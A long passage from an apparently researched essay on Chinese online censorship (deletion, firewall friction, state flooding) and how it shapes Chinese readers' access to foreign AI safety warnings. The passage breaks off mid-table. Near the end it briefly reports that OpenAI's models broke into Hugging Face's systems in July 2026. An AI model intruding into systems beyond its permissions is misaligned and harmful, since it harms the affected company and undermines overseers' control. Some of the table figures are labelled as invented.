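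Yun Tai and King-wa Fu (2020), in *Specificity, Conflict, and Focal Point*, compared 2,280 censored WeChat articles with 2,280 matched uncensored ones to find what distinguishes them. Readers who open a censored article see a notice in its place. Fu (2021), in *A Systematic Analysis of Social Media Censorship in China*, translates one that attributes the removal to a user's complaint that the platform had confirmed.

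Censors were more likely to remove articles that used specific terms or signalled internal or external conflict. Tai and Fu explain this with the idea of a focal point, a subject that draws many people's attention without anyone arranging it. Censors want to prevent such a subject from leading readers to "think toward undesirable directions". On this account, an article that names a city, a company and an accident involving a driverless car would be at greater risk than a general essay about automation. The study can't be used to estimate how likely either is to be removed, because the researchers chose one surviving article for every deleted one, so half of their sample was censored whatever the true rate on WeChat.

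This finding also weakens the collective action theory less than it may seem to. People who want to act together need to settle on the same grievance, and often on the same place and time. A censor who prevents these focal points from forming makes gatherings less likely, even if no article mentions a gathering.

Some blocking on WeChat fits neither theory. For *Managing the Message*, Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, tested which keywords WeChat blocked around the Party congress of October 2017. The blocking began more than a year before the congress. WeChat blocked references to power struggles among the leaders, but also neutral references to official Party policies and ideology. Researchers later counted 531 blocked keyword combinations. Blocking was broadest during the congress, and about a year afterwards roughly three-quarters of the combinations no longer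 triggered it. A message that mentioned a Party policy without comment could therefore be blocked in October 2017 but go through if sent a year later. Timing may matter just as much for a harmless remark about AI policy.

Criticism may also be safer in public than among acquaintances. *Censorship in the Semi-Private Domain* (2021) examined online spaces that only a limited circle of people can read. Censors there treated criticism of the government and calls for collective action "with equal hostility", whereas in public they are more likely to disregard criticism. The study also found evidence that people as well as software took part in this censorship. A defender of the collective action theory could reply that people organise among acquaintances, so an angry remark in a private group is closer to a gathering than the same remark on a public page. That is plausible, but it extends the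 theory, because King's team sorted events by whether people had gathered or might gather, not by who could read a post.

### Who the critic is

In *Who not what*, Gallagher and Miller (2021) infer from platforms' reports to the government that control is selective and often depends on who is posting. Opinion leaders attract the most scrutiny because they are more likely to set off viral discussion.

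Their result is about which users a company reports, not which posts it deletes. A company might delete an unknown woman's post without reporting her, or report a celebrity but leave his post online. King could also reply that influence is part of collective action potential, since someone with a million followers can more easily bring people together. The 2011 coding rules already counted events concerning past organisers as having that potential.

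Every post in the 2014 experiment came from an account that the research team had opened, and such accounts are unlikely to have had many followers. King and his colleagues found that censors treated criticism of policy no more harshly than praise. This supports the idea that obscure critics are safe, but it offers little reassurance to a famous scientist who attacks the government's AI strategy.

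Evidence from a leaked database suggests the opposite. *Censoring the Intellectual Public Space in China* analysed the records of a website that republishes essays by Chinese intellectuals, covering 144,280 articles by 28,494 authors published between January 2000 and August 2020. Officials from the Central Propaganda Department, the CAC or the internet police had ordered the site to take down 5,406 of them, just under 4 per cent. The records show which articles officials wanted removed, whereas a deletion on Weibo may reflect only the company's caution. However, editors and authors had already withheld some writing on their own.

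The researchers found that officials were more likely to remove individual articles that contradicted basic national policies, the official version of history or values that the state promotes. Officials also silenced some authors completely, and the main predictor of this was a record of derogatory attacks on the Party's supreme leaders. The published totals imply that 204 authors had no article left on the site, though some may have written only one or two.

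An author's influence, the subjects he wrote about and whether he had taken part in a national resistance movement had little or no effect on complete bans. The result on resistance movements fits poorly with the collective action theory, which suggests that censors would worry most about people with a history of protest. Officials also did not remove specific articles more often than general ones, although Tai and Fu had found that pattern on WeChat.

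The database also seems to conflict with King's evidence on the one-child policy. Family planning was a designated basic national policy, yet in 2011 censors left up a post that called the one-child policy brutal. *Censoring the Intellectual Public Space in China* suggests that censors apply different standards in different places. Social media posts are often short, anonymous and about immediate concerns, whereas a signed essay can offer a developed alternative to the official position. If so, an angry remark about AI policy may be safer than a careful argument that China should abandon its national AI plan. But even on this closely watched site, about 96 per cent of published articles were not removed.

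Critics who were invited to comment probably have some protection, and obscure critics are probably less likely to be reported to the government. The evidence on whether obscurity also prevents deletion is mixed. The best evidence for the broad claim that criticism is safe comes from public posts by ordinary users between 2011 and 2013, and the claim is much weaker for signed essays and group chats.

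### Why a government would leave criticism up

A government that could delete all criticism might still choose to allow some. The political scientist Peter Lorentzen explained why in a 2014 formal model of Chinese censorship. Central leaders struggle to monitor local officials, and journalists help by exposing corrupt or incompetent ones. But if citizens see too much bad news at once, they may realise how widespread discontent is and turn against the regime. The leaders' best policy is therefore to permit some critical reporting, but less when discontent is high. *Censoring the Intellectual Public Space in China* quotes his argument that partial permission "will always be preferable to complete censorship".

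In the research review *Information Control in Autocracies*, Talgatova (2026) likewise explains that rulers who want to manage threats from the public need information about its preferences and grievances. If they delete every complaint, they lose some of that information.

The benefits of allowing criticism differ by level of government. *"Supervision by Public Opinion" or by Government Officials?* (2017) argues that criticism of local bureaus helps the central government make local officials comply and improves public opinion of the centre. Local leaders can also use it to establish authority over their subordinates. Chen's *Criticism in News and Its Effects on Authoritarian Duration in China* describes a "fractured" system of censorship, in which central and local governments may want different things, news organisations want to make money and some journalists want to expose wrongdoing.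 Criticism gets through where those interests diverge. A complaint that a city's transport bureau ignored the dangers of driverless taxis should therefore have a better chance of getting through than a complaint about the national strategy that encouraged the bureau to license them.

The collective action theory is compatible with most of this. King's team made a similar suggestion about criticism and local officials, and a government can welcome complaints and still delete anything connected with a crowd. Lorentzen's model differs on how long tolerance lasts, since leaders can withdraw it when discontent rises, before anyone has gathered.

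Some criticism may survive because a company ignored its instructions. Blake Miller found that Weibo sometimes disobeyed censorship directives in order to keep users engaged, so a surviving post doesn't prove that officials tolerated it. But disobedience could explain the pattern in King's data only if companies ignored orders to remove criticism of policy much more often than orders to remove posts about protests. They may have done so if they expected a harsher penalty for leaving up posts about protests, but nobody appears to have tested this.

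*Censorship, the Media, and the Market in China* (2020) describes how state-owned enterprises and large private firms press the state to censor negative reports about them. A warning about the safety of a firm's AI system could therefore be removed for commercial reasons, even if it doesn't criticize the government.

### The backlash against Megvii

Megvii, a Chinese AI start-up, developed a surveillance system for schools that analysed pupils' faces and emotions. After a demonstration video appeared on Weibo, users widely criticised the company. Mao dates this to 2018 and reports that, after the backlash, the Ministry of Education issued guidance on mobile apps in education and said it intended to regulate the use of AI in schools. The ministry's document dates from 2019.

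Mao uses the case to show that online criticism can expose a company's failings and put pressure on the government to hold it accountable. The evidence for this pressure is mostly that the guidance followed the criticism. The guidance covered educational apps in general, so the ministry may have planned it before anyone complained about Megvii. Still, many users criticised an AI system, and the government then moved in the direction they wanted.

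The case is limited evidence about policy critique. The critics were attacking a private company over harm to schoolchildren, so this was mainly a grievance warning. They didn't have to challenge the Party or gather outside a school, and the ministry could respond by presenting itself as the children's protector. Both the collective action theory and strategic tolerance predict that censors would leave such posts up. A harder test would be a burst of posts blaming the ministry for letting schools adopt the system.

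Discussion of AI's ethics continued. In 2020 a journalism student at Tsinghua University interviewed two young Megvii researchers about it for a popular video on the video-sharing site Bilibili. But earlier research that Mao cites found little critical debate in social media posts about AI as a whole. The posts largely followed state media in stressing the economic benefits. Censorship could explain this, but so could self-censorship or enthusiasm for the technology.

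### After the controls tightened

Much of the evidence that censors tolerate criticism of policy dates from before or during 2012 to 2014, when the leadership centralised internet policy and closed channels for public deliberation. King's 2011 data predate this change, and his team's experiment ran in the middle of it. Gueorguiev and Malesky's correction reanalyses the same 2011 data. The directives in Tai's study also date from 2014 or earlier.

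Studies published between 2018 and 2021 found more hostility to criticism than earlier studies did. Censorship may have become stricter, but the later studies also examined different groups and settings, including media professionals and semi-private messages. To show that tolerance had fallen, researchers would need to apply one method to both periods. The essay database covers both periods, but its overall removal rate combines two decades of data, so that rate can't show a change over time.

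The change is clearer for economic news. Reporters once had some freedom to cover the economy, according to *Censorship, the Media, and the Market in China*, but the state has since clamped down and even arrested people who reported bad news. "Beijing's economic censorship" came first in the headline of Freedom House's *China Media Bulletin 184* (September 2024). This matters for AI because a forecast that automation will put millions out of work is bad economic news, whether or not its author blames the government.

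In *Why the everyday is essential*, Jeroen de Kloet and Thomas Poell (2025) study how WeChat users who are not activists still talk about politics while navigating censorship and surveillance. Censors now also remove content with no obvious political meaning. Zirui Yang argues in *Censoring the Small Stuff* that this makes censorship seem normal, which would help explain why citizens often express little opposition to it. If so, censors risk less public backlash when they delete a policy critique than they would if they removed only political posts.

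## Friction and the porous firewall: why foreign warnings get through to some readers

Chinese censors can delete a post from Weibo, but they can only make an essay on a foreign website harder to reach. Most of the best-known warnings about AI appear first in English on foreign sites, so their audience in China depends less on deletion than on how much trouble people will take to read them.

### Fear, friction and flooding

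The main account of this kind of control is *Censored* (2018) by Margaret Roberts, who also co-wrote the 2013 and 2014 studies. Roberts treats censorship as a tax on information rather than a ban, and she distinguishes three methods, which New Books Network's *Margaret E. Roberts, "Censored"* summarises. Fear deters people from spreading or seeking information by threatening punishment. Friction makes information take more time or money to get. Flooding means publishing other material to distract or confuse people or to dilute the information.

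Fear works only on people who know about the threat, so a government that relied on it would have to publicize what it wanted to hide. Roberts said in Asia Experts Forum's *Molly Roberts on Censored* (2020) that the Chinese government uses fear particularly against journalists and social media users with large followings. Ordinary users are more likely to meet friction, such as a foreign site that will not load, a post that has disappeared, or a search that returns only harmless results.

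Each of these has an innocent explanation. Web pages sometimes fail to load in any country, and people who see dull search results rarely wonder what is missing. In Farrell's interview *China is weaponizing online distraction*, Roberts stressed that friction and flooding steer people elsewhere without making the censorship obvious. Someone who doesn't know a better article exists has no reason to resent missing it or to look for it.

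### A tax on reading

The effect of a tax depends on how many people stop buying when the price goes up. Economists measure this with the elasticity of demand, which for readers is:

**elasticity of demand = percentage fall in readers ÷ percentage rise in the cost of reading**

If the elasticity is 1.5, a 1 per cent rise in cost loses about 1.5 per cent of readers. For larger rises, and assuming that the elasticity stays the same throughout, the formula becomes:

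**readers left = original readers × (old cost ÷ new cost), raised to the power of the elasticity**

Suppose 1,000 people in China would read an article if they could find and open it in one minute. Of these, 900 are casual readers with an elasticity of 1.5, and 100 need the article for their work and have an elasticity of 0.1. The table shows what happens as censors make the article slower to reach. All the figures are invented.

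| Minutes needed to reach the article | Casual readers left | Committed readers left | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| 2 | 318 | 93 | 411 |
| 4 | 113 | 87 | 200 |
| 8 | 40 | 81 | 121 |
| 16 | 14 | 76 | 90 |

A 16-minute wait drives away 91 per cent of the 1,000 readers, even though nobody has forbidden them to read. The share of committed readers rises from one in ten to more than eight in ten. If you asked the 90 who remain whether censorship works, most would truthfully say that it is easy to get around.

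Nobody knows how much friction would reduce the readership of any particular article, and the effect would depend on how much readers expect to gain from reading it. Roberts claims that most people are impatient, so even small obstacles have large effects, particularly when people don't notice the censorship.

### Who crosses in ordinary times

Roberts regards the Great Firewall's porousness as a strength. The economists Yuyu Chen and David Yang similarly argue in *The Impact of Media Censorship* (2019) that a porous barrier can work because few people want the political information behind it.

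During Chen and Yang's research, from 2015 to 2017, the firewall blocked 12 of the world's 100 busiest websites and nine of its 20 leading news sites, including the BBC, Reuters and the *New York Times*. Some people reached these sites through a virtual private network (VPN), a service that routes traffic through a computer abroad. Chen and Yang report that VPNs cost between nothing and 25 dollars a month, yet only about 3 per cent of Chinese internet users regularly bought one. Other estimates of the share of users who got around the firewall range from 1 to 15 per cent.

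The government could have disrupted these services far more than it did. It temporarily cut off some of the cheaper ones at sensitive times, such as the legislature's annual meeting in March, and Chen and Yang presume that it usually left them alone because many businesses relied on them. The March shutdowns suggest that officials tolerated at least some of the gaps, but they don't show whether officials did so for the sake of business or designed the gaps to keep the public docile.

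Hobbs and Roberts (2017), in *How Sudden Censorship Can Increase Access to Information*, used Twitter posts that carried a location to estimate how many people crossed the firewall. In 2014 about 160,000 people a day were posting from mainland China, or 0.026 per cent of its internet users. In Hong Kong, which the firewall does not cover, the figure was about 90,000, or 1.7 per cent, a share some 65 times as high. People who cross the firewall may be reluctant to publish their location, in which case the true gap is smaller, but it would have to be far smaller for the firewall to look ineffective.

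The people who crossed the firewall were unusual. Nearly half of those posting from the mainland had set their accounts to English, and many were probably foreigners. Even those with Chinese-language accounts lived mostly in cities and talked more about technology and politics than Weibo users did.

### The sudden loss of Instagram

On 29 September 2014, the third day of mass protests in Hong Kong, the Chinese government blocked Instagram, which had millions of users on the mainland. Most of them had shown little interest in politics. Hobbs and Roberts used the block to study what happens when something popular suddenly becomes harder to reach.

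The sample contained 419,279 Instagram posts from September and October with locations in mainland China, drawn from areas chosen in proportion to population. An average of 6,368 different users appeared in it each day before the block and 3,376 afterwards. So 53 per cent kept using Instagram, although only a small minority of Chinese internet users had ever crossed the firewall. Those who stayed had received more likes and comments before the block than those who left, which suggests that habit and friendships kept them on Instagram.

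Many of them must have been crossing the firewall for the first time. On 28 September an app called VPN Express ranked 1,229th among iPhone downloads in China, and the next day it ranked sixth. Four of the ten most downloaded free productivity apps that day were VPNs.

To estimate the total, Hobbs and Roberts assumed that 5 per cent of China's roughly 611 million internet users had been on Instagram. That gives about 30 million users, of whom 53 per cent, or 16 million, would have stayed. Under a different assumption about how many people tag their location, the number falls to 8 million. The 5 per cent is a guess based on a survey of Facebook use, so the evidence supports no estimate more precise than "millions".

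People who had got past the firewall to reach their photographs could then use other blocked foreign sites too. New Twitter accounts on the mainland rose by more than 600 per cent on the day of the block, with no similar jump in Hong Kong. The new users mostly followed entertainers and athletes. On their first day they mentioned Hong Kong politics less often than established users, but by the second day they mentioned it about as often. Views of Chinese-language Wikipedia pages that the firewall blocked also rose sharply, including pages on the 1989 Tiananmen protests and on Chinese leaders. The Wikipedia figures are weaker evidence because they count readers anywhere in the world, although people already outside the firewall had little reason to look up Tiananmen that week.

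Hobbs and Roberts call this a gateway effect. It differs from the better-known Streisand effect, in which banning something makes more people want to see it. Instagram lost nearly half its active users after the ban, while the audience grew for other sites that the government had blocked years before.

Hobbs and Roberts expect a gateway effect when a block is sudden enough to interrupt a habit, people have no good substitute, and the risk of punishment is low. Google lost its Chinese users more gradually. After a dispute in 2010, they write, the government slowed Google's services for years and only blocked them outright in 2014, perhaps so that people would stop using them without having an urgent reason to get around the firewall. A gateway effect may also prompt the government to strengthen the firewall. From November 2014 VPN users reported growing trouble with their connections, and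 in January 2015 the government was said to have upgraded the firewall, but Hobbs and Roberts could not establish that the Instagram episode was the cause.

### Free access for students in Beijing

The Instagram users crossed because they wanted something on the other side. Chen and Yang asked whether people would read foreign political news if crossing cost them nothing. In November 2015 they recruited 1,807 undergraduates from two universities in Beijing, one of them among the most selective in China. They set aside 331 who already used a tool to get around the firewall and assigned the other 1,476 at random to four groups:

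- 313 received a fast, reliable tool free for 18 months;
- 650 received the tool and four months of encouragement to read foreign news;
- 328 received the encouragement but no tool;
- 185 received neither.

The server recorded which foreign sites the students visited, with their consent. Chen and Yang could tell how long a student spent on YouTube but not what she watched, because sites such as Google and YouTube encrypt their traffic.

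Only 55 per cent of the students who received the tool alone ever activated it, despite repeated reminders. The researchers also gave away accounts for a Chinese video service at the same time, and 86 per cent of the winners activated theirs within a week. More than a quarter of the students who activated the tool stopped using it or hardly used it. Fewer than 5 per cent of the regular users visited foreign news sites more than twice a week. These rates imply that at most about six of the 313 students became regular readers of foreign news.

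They did not lack time, since regular users in this group spent an average of 79 minutes a day on foreign websites, including more than 17 on Google services and nine on YouTube. Fear is also an unlikely explanation, because well over half of both men and women used the tool to look at pornography at least once, although they knew a server was recording their visits.

The encouragement began with two months of newsletters that introduced foreign outlets and pointed out that they reported sensitive events differently from domestic outlets. The newsletters had no visible effect on what the students read. Over the next two months the researchers set four quizzes, each paying $2.50 for a correct answer that students could find in a couple of minutes on the front page of the Chinese edition of the *New York Times*. Students who had activated the tool began to spend 5.6 minutes a week on the site.

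After the paid quizzes stopped, students with access and encouragement still spent 3.4 minutes a week longer on the site than students with access alone, even counting those who had never activated the tool. The difference is modest, but American subscribers spent only about 13 minutes a week on the paper's main site. The students also read more when there was more to learn. Their weekly reading rose 157 per cent above its average when newspapers published the Panama Papers, a leak about offshore wealth that Chinese media did not report freely. When the free subscriptions ended, 23 per cent paid to continue.

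Reading foreign news changed what the students knew and thought. They became more pessimistic about the Chinese economy, more sceptical of the government and more likely to plan on studying abroad, though no more likely to protest. Little of this knowledge spread. If a student read foreign news and knew about a sensitive event, her roommate was 12.7 percentage points more likely to answer a question about it correctly. Chen and Yang's model suggests that sensitive news would not spread through the whole student population even if many more students had free access, but would if all of them also received the encouragement.

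David Yang told the American Economic Association that "We need to tell people where to look". His own experiment suggests that this is not enough. Newsletters told students where to look, but nothing changed until quizzes gave them a reason to read. Because the quizzes always followed the newsletters, the experiment can't show whether quizzes alone would have worked.

These results both support and complicate Roberts's account. If friction alone had kept the students away, removing it should have produced more than a handful of readers. But years of friction may also have taught them to expect little from foreign news. Chen and Yang conclude that students underestimated its value and came to trust it more once they had read some. The participants were also unusual in being educated and mostly from an elite university, and a quarter dropped out before the final survey. Most Chinese adults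 might respond less, or more because they start out knowing less.

### The first months of COVID-19

Demand can also rise without a researcher's help. Roberts calls crises, together with sudden and visible censorship, the "Achilles heel of friction", according to Stanford APARC's *China's Great Firewall Is Built on Friction-based Censorship, Says Margaret Roberts*. In January 2020, people in Wuhan needed to know how dangerous a new virus was, and official news was slow to report it.

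*COVID-19 increased censorship circumvention and access to sensitive topics in China* (Chang, Hobbs and colleagues, 2022) tracks how people in China got around censorship during the pandemic. As Wuhan and the surrounding province locked down, a VPN app rose sharply in the rankings of China's App Store, according to The Economist's *Covid-19 inspired people to circumvent censorship in China*. The number of people posting on Twitter from mainland locations rose by up to 40 per cent, and long afterwards it was still about 10 per cent higher than before.

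Chinese-language accounts also gained more followers than would be expected from the growth among users in Hong Kong, which was not in lockdown. UCLA Luskin puts the extra growth at 31 per cent for international news agencies, 42 per cent for citizen journalists and 28 per cent for activists. It was 8 per cent for pornography accounts, so the newcomers wanted more than entertainment. More people also read Wikipedia pages unrelated to the virus, such as those about the Tiananmen protests and Ai Weiwei.

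The COVID study is only a partly independent check on the Instagram one, because it shares two authors, Hobbs and Roberts, and relies on much the same measures. But people crossed the firewall in 2014 because the government had blocked Instagram, which they used every day, and in 2020 because an emergency made them want information they had previously ignored. In both cases they went on to read about subjects unrelated to their reason for crossing.

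### What a warning in English costs a Chinese reader

Suppose an American researcher publishes a long essay arguing that superintelligence could escape human control. To read it, someone in Shanghai must hear that it exists, reach the site, know enough English to follow a technical argument, and spend perhaps an hour on it. The firewall affects only one of these requirements, reaching the site, and only if it blocks that site. So even without censorship, few people in China would read most English warnings.

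An engineer at a Chinese AI company has already overcome most of these obstacles. He reads research papers in English, probably uses foreign software and hears about new essays from colleagues. The studies did not cover AI engineers, but the people they found crossing the firewall were much like him in that they lived in cities and talked about technology. In Chen and Yang's sample, 22 per cent of students at the elite university already had a tool to bypass the firewall before the experiment, compared with 3.4 per cent at the lower-ranked one. The students who had one came from richer and better-connected families.

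Friction therefore limits who reads a text more than it suppresses the text. A foreign warning may reach many of the people who build AI in China, and some who advise the government, while most of the public never hears of it. The AI builders and advisers pose little threat to a government worried about crowds, but if the warning is right, they are among the people its author most needs to reach.

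Translators mainly help casual readers reach foreign warnings. In the invented example, cutting the time required from 16 minutes to one would add only 24 committed readers but 886 casual ones. Posting a Chinese version on WeChat or Zhihu lets readers avoid both the language barrier and the firewall. It also brings the warning within reach of domestic censors, who cannot delete the foreign original but may remove the translation the same day.

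A link to the English original, or a post recommending it, helps much less. The students' newsletters made such recommendations and had no effect. Translation may not be enough either. The *New York Times* site in Chen and Yang's experiment was in Chinese and free to read, but most students ignored it until someone paid them to look.

The five kinds of warning also differ in how hard they are to reach. An abstract warning in Chinese can appear on a domestic platform, where people can read it with almost no effort. A geopolitical warning that calls the Communist Party a danger to the world would be risky to publish there, so most people could read it only on foreign sites. Its Chinese audience is probably smaller for that reason alone, even if censors never delete a copy.

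### Why a ban could attract readers

If censors suddenly banned a translated warning that many people were reading, some might look for it because it had disappeared. Chen and Yang saw something similar in April 2016, when China blocked *The Economist* after it criticised the country's leaders. Students in their experiment who noticed the block spent significantly more time reading the magazine. The experiment did not randomise who noticed, though, and those who did were probably the students who already cared most.

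Banning an essay is less likely to produce the gateway effect, because people don't open the same essay every day. Foreign software is a closer parallel to Instagram. If the government suddenly blocked a coding tool that Chinese programmers used for work, and no domestic product could replace it, many would look for a way to keep using it. Some might then come across warnings about AI that they had never sought, or they might read only about other subjects. According to Hobbs and Roberts, people who used VPNs to reach blocked sites in 2014 were not punished. If the risk of punishment has risen since then, the effect would be weaker.

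So censors who want people to ignore a warning have good reason to act quietly. If a platform only ranks a post lower, the post's author and readers will have nothing definite to complain about. Acting quietly also makes friction hard to detect from outside.

An AI accident could raise demand for foreign information, as the virus did, if it threatened people in China directly. A cyberattack that stopped mobile payments for a week would give millions of people an urgent reason to ask what AI systems can do, and some would distrust the official answer. A distant accident would give them less reason to look abroad, especially if domestic news covered it. In July 2026 OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, an American company that hosts AI models. Chinese state media covered the attack widely, according to Chan's (2026) *New York Times* opinion article *China is scared of AI*,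 so readers in China did not need to cross the firewall to learn of it.

### Whether Chinese readers want the warnings

Demand for these warnings in China may be low for reasons unrelated to the firewall. *The surprising reasons China is sceptical of AI safety calls* (2026), Lily Kuo's report in The Straits Times, begins with the Silicon Valley nightmare of an AI that nobody can stop. She writes that Beijing could simply pull the plug, impose an internet blackout and round up those responsible. According to a caption, such warnings feel "remote and distinctly Western" to many in China. Someone who trusts the state to switch off any machine has little reason to seek out an essay on loss of control.

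Chan's explanation is more technical. American AI companies are focusing on systems that can improve their successors, and some of their leaders think they may soon lose control of this process. Chinese companies have less computing power and believe that point is still far off, and policymakers seem to agree. Officials worry more about deepfakes of leaders, chatbots that contradict the official position on Taiwan, and users who become dependent on AI companions. Chinese political leaders and company founders do not speak of human extinction as some of their American counterparts have.

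National rivalry may add to the doubt. Chan writes that Chinese companies are trying to move faster and close the performance gap with American ones. When the head of a leading American company calls for everyone to slow down, a Chinese reader could reasonably wonder whether he is trying to protect humanity or his company's lead. That suspicion would make a foreign warning less persuasive even to someone who could read it easily.

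Both articles describe a general mood without presenting a survey. Chan's evidence is mainly about officials and companies, whose views may differ from those of the public. Mao, however, describes Zhihu users worrying about humanity's future. Their posts date from before ChatGPT, but they suggest that the worry is not wholly foreign.

Official language is also changing. Xi mentioned the risk of "loss of control" in July 2026, and a senior cybersecurity official at the CAC has since warned of "extreme loss of control", citing the American incidents. This could make abstract warnings seem less foreign, and people who read about the danger in state media may grow more curious about it. But readers who already have a domestic account of the risk have less reason to seek a foreign one, and the domestic account can place the danger in American laboratories.

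Low interest and effective censorship can produce the same small readership. Suppose a million people in China might come across a foreign warning and 10,000 read it. Perhaps 200,000 wanted to and friction stopped 95 per cent of them, or perhaps only 10,000 wanted to and nothing stopped them. Removing the friction would distinguish the two cases, because the audience would grow twentyfold in the first and stay the same in the second.

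Chen and Yang ran a similar test with foreign news, and at first readers seemed to have little interest in it. Encouraging them to read it then increased their interest. A test lasting a few weeks could therefore miss interest that censorship had stunted and wrongly suggest that it never existed. Nobody appears to have run a similar experiment with warnings about AI. Posting a translation on a domestic platform comes closest, but a small audience there would prove little without evidence that the platform had not quietly hidden the post.

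## Flooding: crowding warnings out with other content

Even if a warning about AI isn't deleted and is on a platform that anyone in China can open, few people may read it because other posts bury it. Roberts counts such flooding, along with fear and friction, among the government's methods of control. The best evidence for it comes from a study of government workers who pose as ordinary users when they post online. Chinese internet users call them the 50 Cent Party, after a rumour that the government pays them half a yuan (about eight US cents) for each post.

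### The Zhanggong emails

In December 2014 an anonymous blogger published two years of emails from the Internet Propaganda Office of Zhanggong, a district of about 470,000 people in Jiangxi province. Workers had sent the office copies of their posts to claim credit for completed assignments, so the emails show who wrote what. *How the Chinese Government Fabricates Social Media Posts for Strategic Distraction* (King, Pan and Roberts, 2017) extracted 43,757 posts from them.

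Employees of more than 200 government agencies, including the tax bureau, the sports bureau and the district court, wrote 99.3 per cent of these posts. The researchers found no sign that anyone was paid 50 cents a post, and they guess that the work was part of the employees' ordinary jobs.

Journalists, internet users and most scholars had believed that these workers argued with the government's critics. The researchers collected 128 posts by people whom other users had accused of belonging to the 50 Cent Party. Most of those posts argued or taunted, unlike the leaked posts.

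| Type of post | Posts by accused users | Leaked Zhanggong posts | Similar accounts in 100 counties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taunts foreign countries | 29% | Almost none | 4% |
| Argues, for or against someone | 36% | Almost none | 4% |
| Praises or suggests without arguing | 22% | 14% | 9% |
| Reports facts | 8% | Few | 18% |
| Cheers for China | 5% | 80% | 64% |

Cheerleading here means patriotism, slogans, gratitude and tributes to heroes, without praise for a particular leader or policy. One typical post reads "I love China".

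To extend the study from one district to the rest of the country, the researchers needed a way to recognise such accounts without reading their posts, since they wanted to find out what the posts contained. They studied 498 Weibo accounts that the emails identified. Some belonged to employees who mixed assigned posts with news of their children. Others, which the researchers call exclusive accounts, published almost only assigned posts. The researchers classed an account as exclusive if it had commented on or forwarded something from the local government's Weibo page and had ten followers or fewer. They then applied these two rules in a random sample of 100 counties.

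The rules miss fake accounts with large followings, which might behave differently. The resulting bias is probably modest, because in Zhanggong accounts outside the exclusive group taunted or argued in 11 per cent of posts, compared with 5 per cent for exclusive accounts.

The team also sent private messages to accounts it had identified this way, praising a comment and asking whether the writer had experience of "public opinion guidance", the official term. Of those who replied, 59 per cent said yes, compared with 57 per cent of known members from Zhanggong and 19 per cent of ordinary users. This supports the method well, but the researchers withheld the sample size to protect the people involved, so nobody else can calculate the margin of error.

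### Cheering and distracting

The evidence that these posts are cheerleading is stronger than the evidence that they are meant to distract. The researchers infer the intent to distract mainly from timing, because the posts came in bursts and some bursts followed unrest. After riots in Shanshan, in Xinjiang, the Zhanggong office circulated an email about the incident at 5:30 p.m. By 8 p.m. it was reporting hundreds of new posts about Xi's "China Dream" slogan, local economic development and similar subjects. Another 3,500 posts followed a railway explosion in Urumqi.

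These two bursts make up only about a tenth of the leaked posts. More than 18,000 posts, about two-fifths of the total, appeared around the Qingming festival, when Chinese people honour the dead. King and colleagues point out that Qingming has a history of protest and that officials prepare for trouble. But a propaganda office might post about martyrs on a day of remembrance even if it expected no trouble. The researchers acknowledge that some of the activity could be ordinary propaganda work, and that they couldn't measure how much it distracted anyone.

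### From one district to 448 million posts

The study's best-known figure is its estimate that the government fabricated about 448 million posts in 2013. The calculation runs as follows:

1. The emails contain 30,215 posts from one year.
2. The emails identify 202 exclusive accounts, but the two rules found 1,031 in the district. Multiplying 30,215 by 1,031/202 gives about 154,000 posts.
3. Dividing by Zhanggong's estimated number of internet users gives 0.531 posts per user.
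4. Applying that rate to Jiangxi province gives 10.65 million posts.
5. Dividing by Jiangxi's 14.68 million internet users gives 0.7255 posts per user, and multiplying by China's 617.58 million users gives 448 million.

The rate per user is higher for the country than for the district because the researchers used two figures for Jiangxi's internet users. They multiplied by about 20 million, which they derived from national averages for cities and countryside, and then divided by 14.68 million. If they had used the district's rate for the whole country, the total would be about 328 million. The higher figure could still be right if people in Zhanggong were less likely to be online than the national average for cities suggests.

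The total also depends on the 829 accounts that the emails don't mention. If only half of them were genuine, the total would fall from 448 million to about 268 million. An early draft put it at 488 million, as MPR News' *Study* (2016) reported. The NZ Herald described the result as plausible but dependent on extrapolation and "educated guesswork", which seems fair. The estimate is good evidence that there were hundreds of millions of posts, but not of a particular number.

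The paper also states, incorrectly, that the government fabricates about one in every 178 posts on commercial sites. By its own figures, 212 million of the fabricated posts went to those sites, out of about 80 billion posts in total, or about one in 380. The other fabricated posts went to government sites. If spread evenly, the posts on commercial sites would be too few to bury other content, so flooding can work only if they arrive together or appear where people are looking.

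The Global Times, which belongs to the Party's main paper, the *People's Daily*, answered the study in a Chinese-language editorial in May 2016. King and colleagues translated it and read it as a tacit admission that the 50 Cent Party exists, because the editorial repeated their main figures without disputing them. This reading is a little generous, since the editorial also accused the researchers of confusing official statements, media reports and ordinary posts, and complained of examples that the newspaper could not verify.

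### Where officials do argue

Blake Miller (2016), in *Automated detection of Chinese Government astroturfers using network and social metadata*, looked for fabricated comments on Chinese news sites. He trained a program on working patterns in the data attached to 70 million comments, and estimated that government workers wrote about 15 per cent of them. That share is far higher than one in 380, but it applies to a much smaller space, where a few early comments can set the tone.

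*Can the Chinese government really control the Internet?* (Gallagher and Miller, 2017) reports that official manuals advise government commentators to "hog the seats on the Internet sofa", meaning to take the first places under an article. Their cheerful comments then push critical ones down the page until censors can delete them. After explosions at a warehouse in Tianjin killed 173 people in August 2015, ordinary commenters were angry about lax enforcement of the rules, while government commenters wrote about sadness, unity and the bravery of the firefighters.

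But the same research also found many argumentative fabricated comments. After an international tribunal in The Hague ruled against China over the South China Sea in 2016, only 36 per cent of the fabricated comments on the ruling were cheerleading. More than half argued for war, insulted Filipinos or other users, or raged at the decision. Censors elsewhere were deleting posts with the same content. Gallagher and Miller conclude that the system is decentralised and that its parts sometimes work against each other.

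These results could be compatible with the Zhanggong study. A county office assigned to post about martyrs has no reason to discuss a maritime dispute, whereas officials and nationalists largely agree when the anger is directed at a foreign country. If so, government workers are less likely to avoid argument when the opponent is foreign. This may apply to warnings about AI, since many of the best-known ones come from Americans.

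*Decentralized Propaganda in the Era of Digital Media* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2025) draws on more than five million Douyin videos from over 18,000 accounts that openly belong to the state. *Propaganda from the Bottom Up*, a research brief from Stanford University's SCCEI, reports that local governments' videos focus more on everyday good deeds than on ideology, and that they attract more likes and comments than central ones. Lu and Pan (2022) had already found that most videos from official accounts had nothing to do with politics. A video of a policeman rescuing a dog takes up a place in the feed even though it is openly official and may not have been made to distract from anything.

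### Telling flooding from argument and agenda-setting

A government can crowd out a warning with other content (flooding), argue against it, or influence how often and in what terms the news covers it (agenda-setting). People often call any large official response flooding. The table separates the three responses by what happens to the warning itself.

| | Flooding | Argument | Agenda-setting |
|---|---|---|---|
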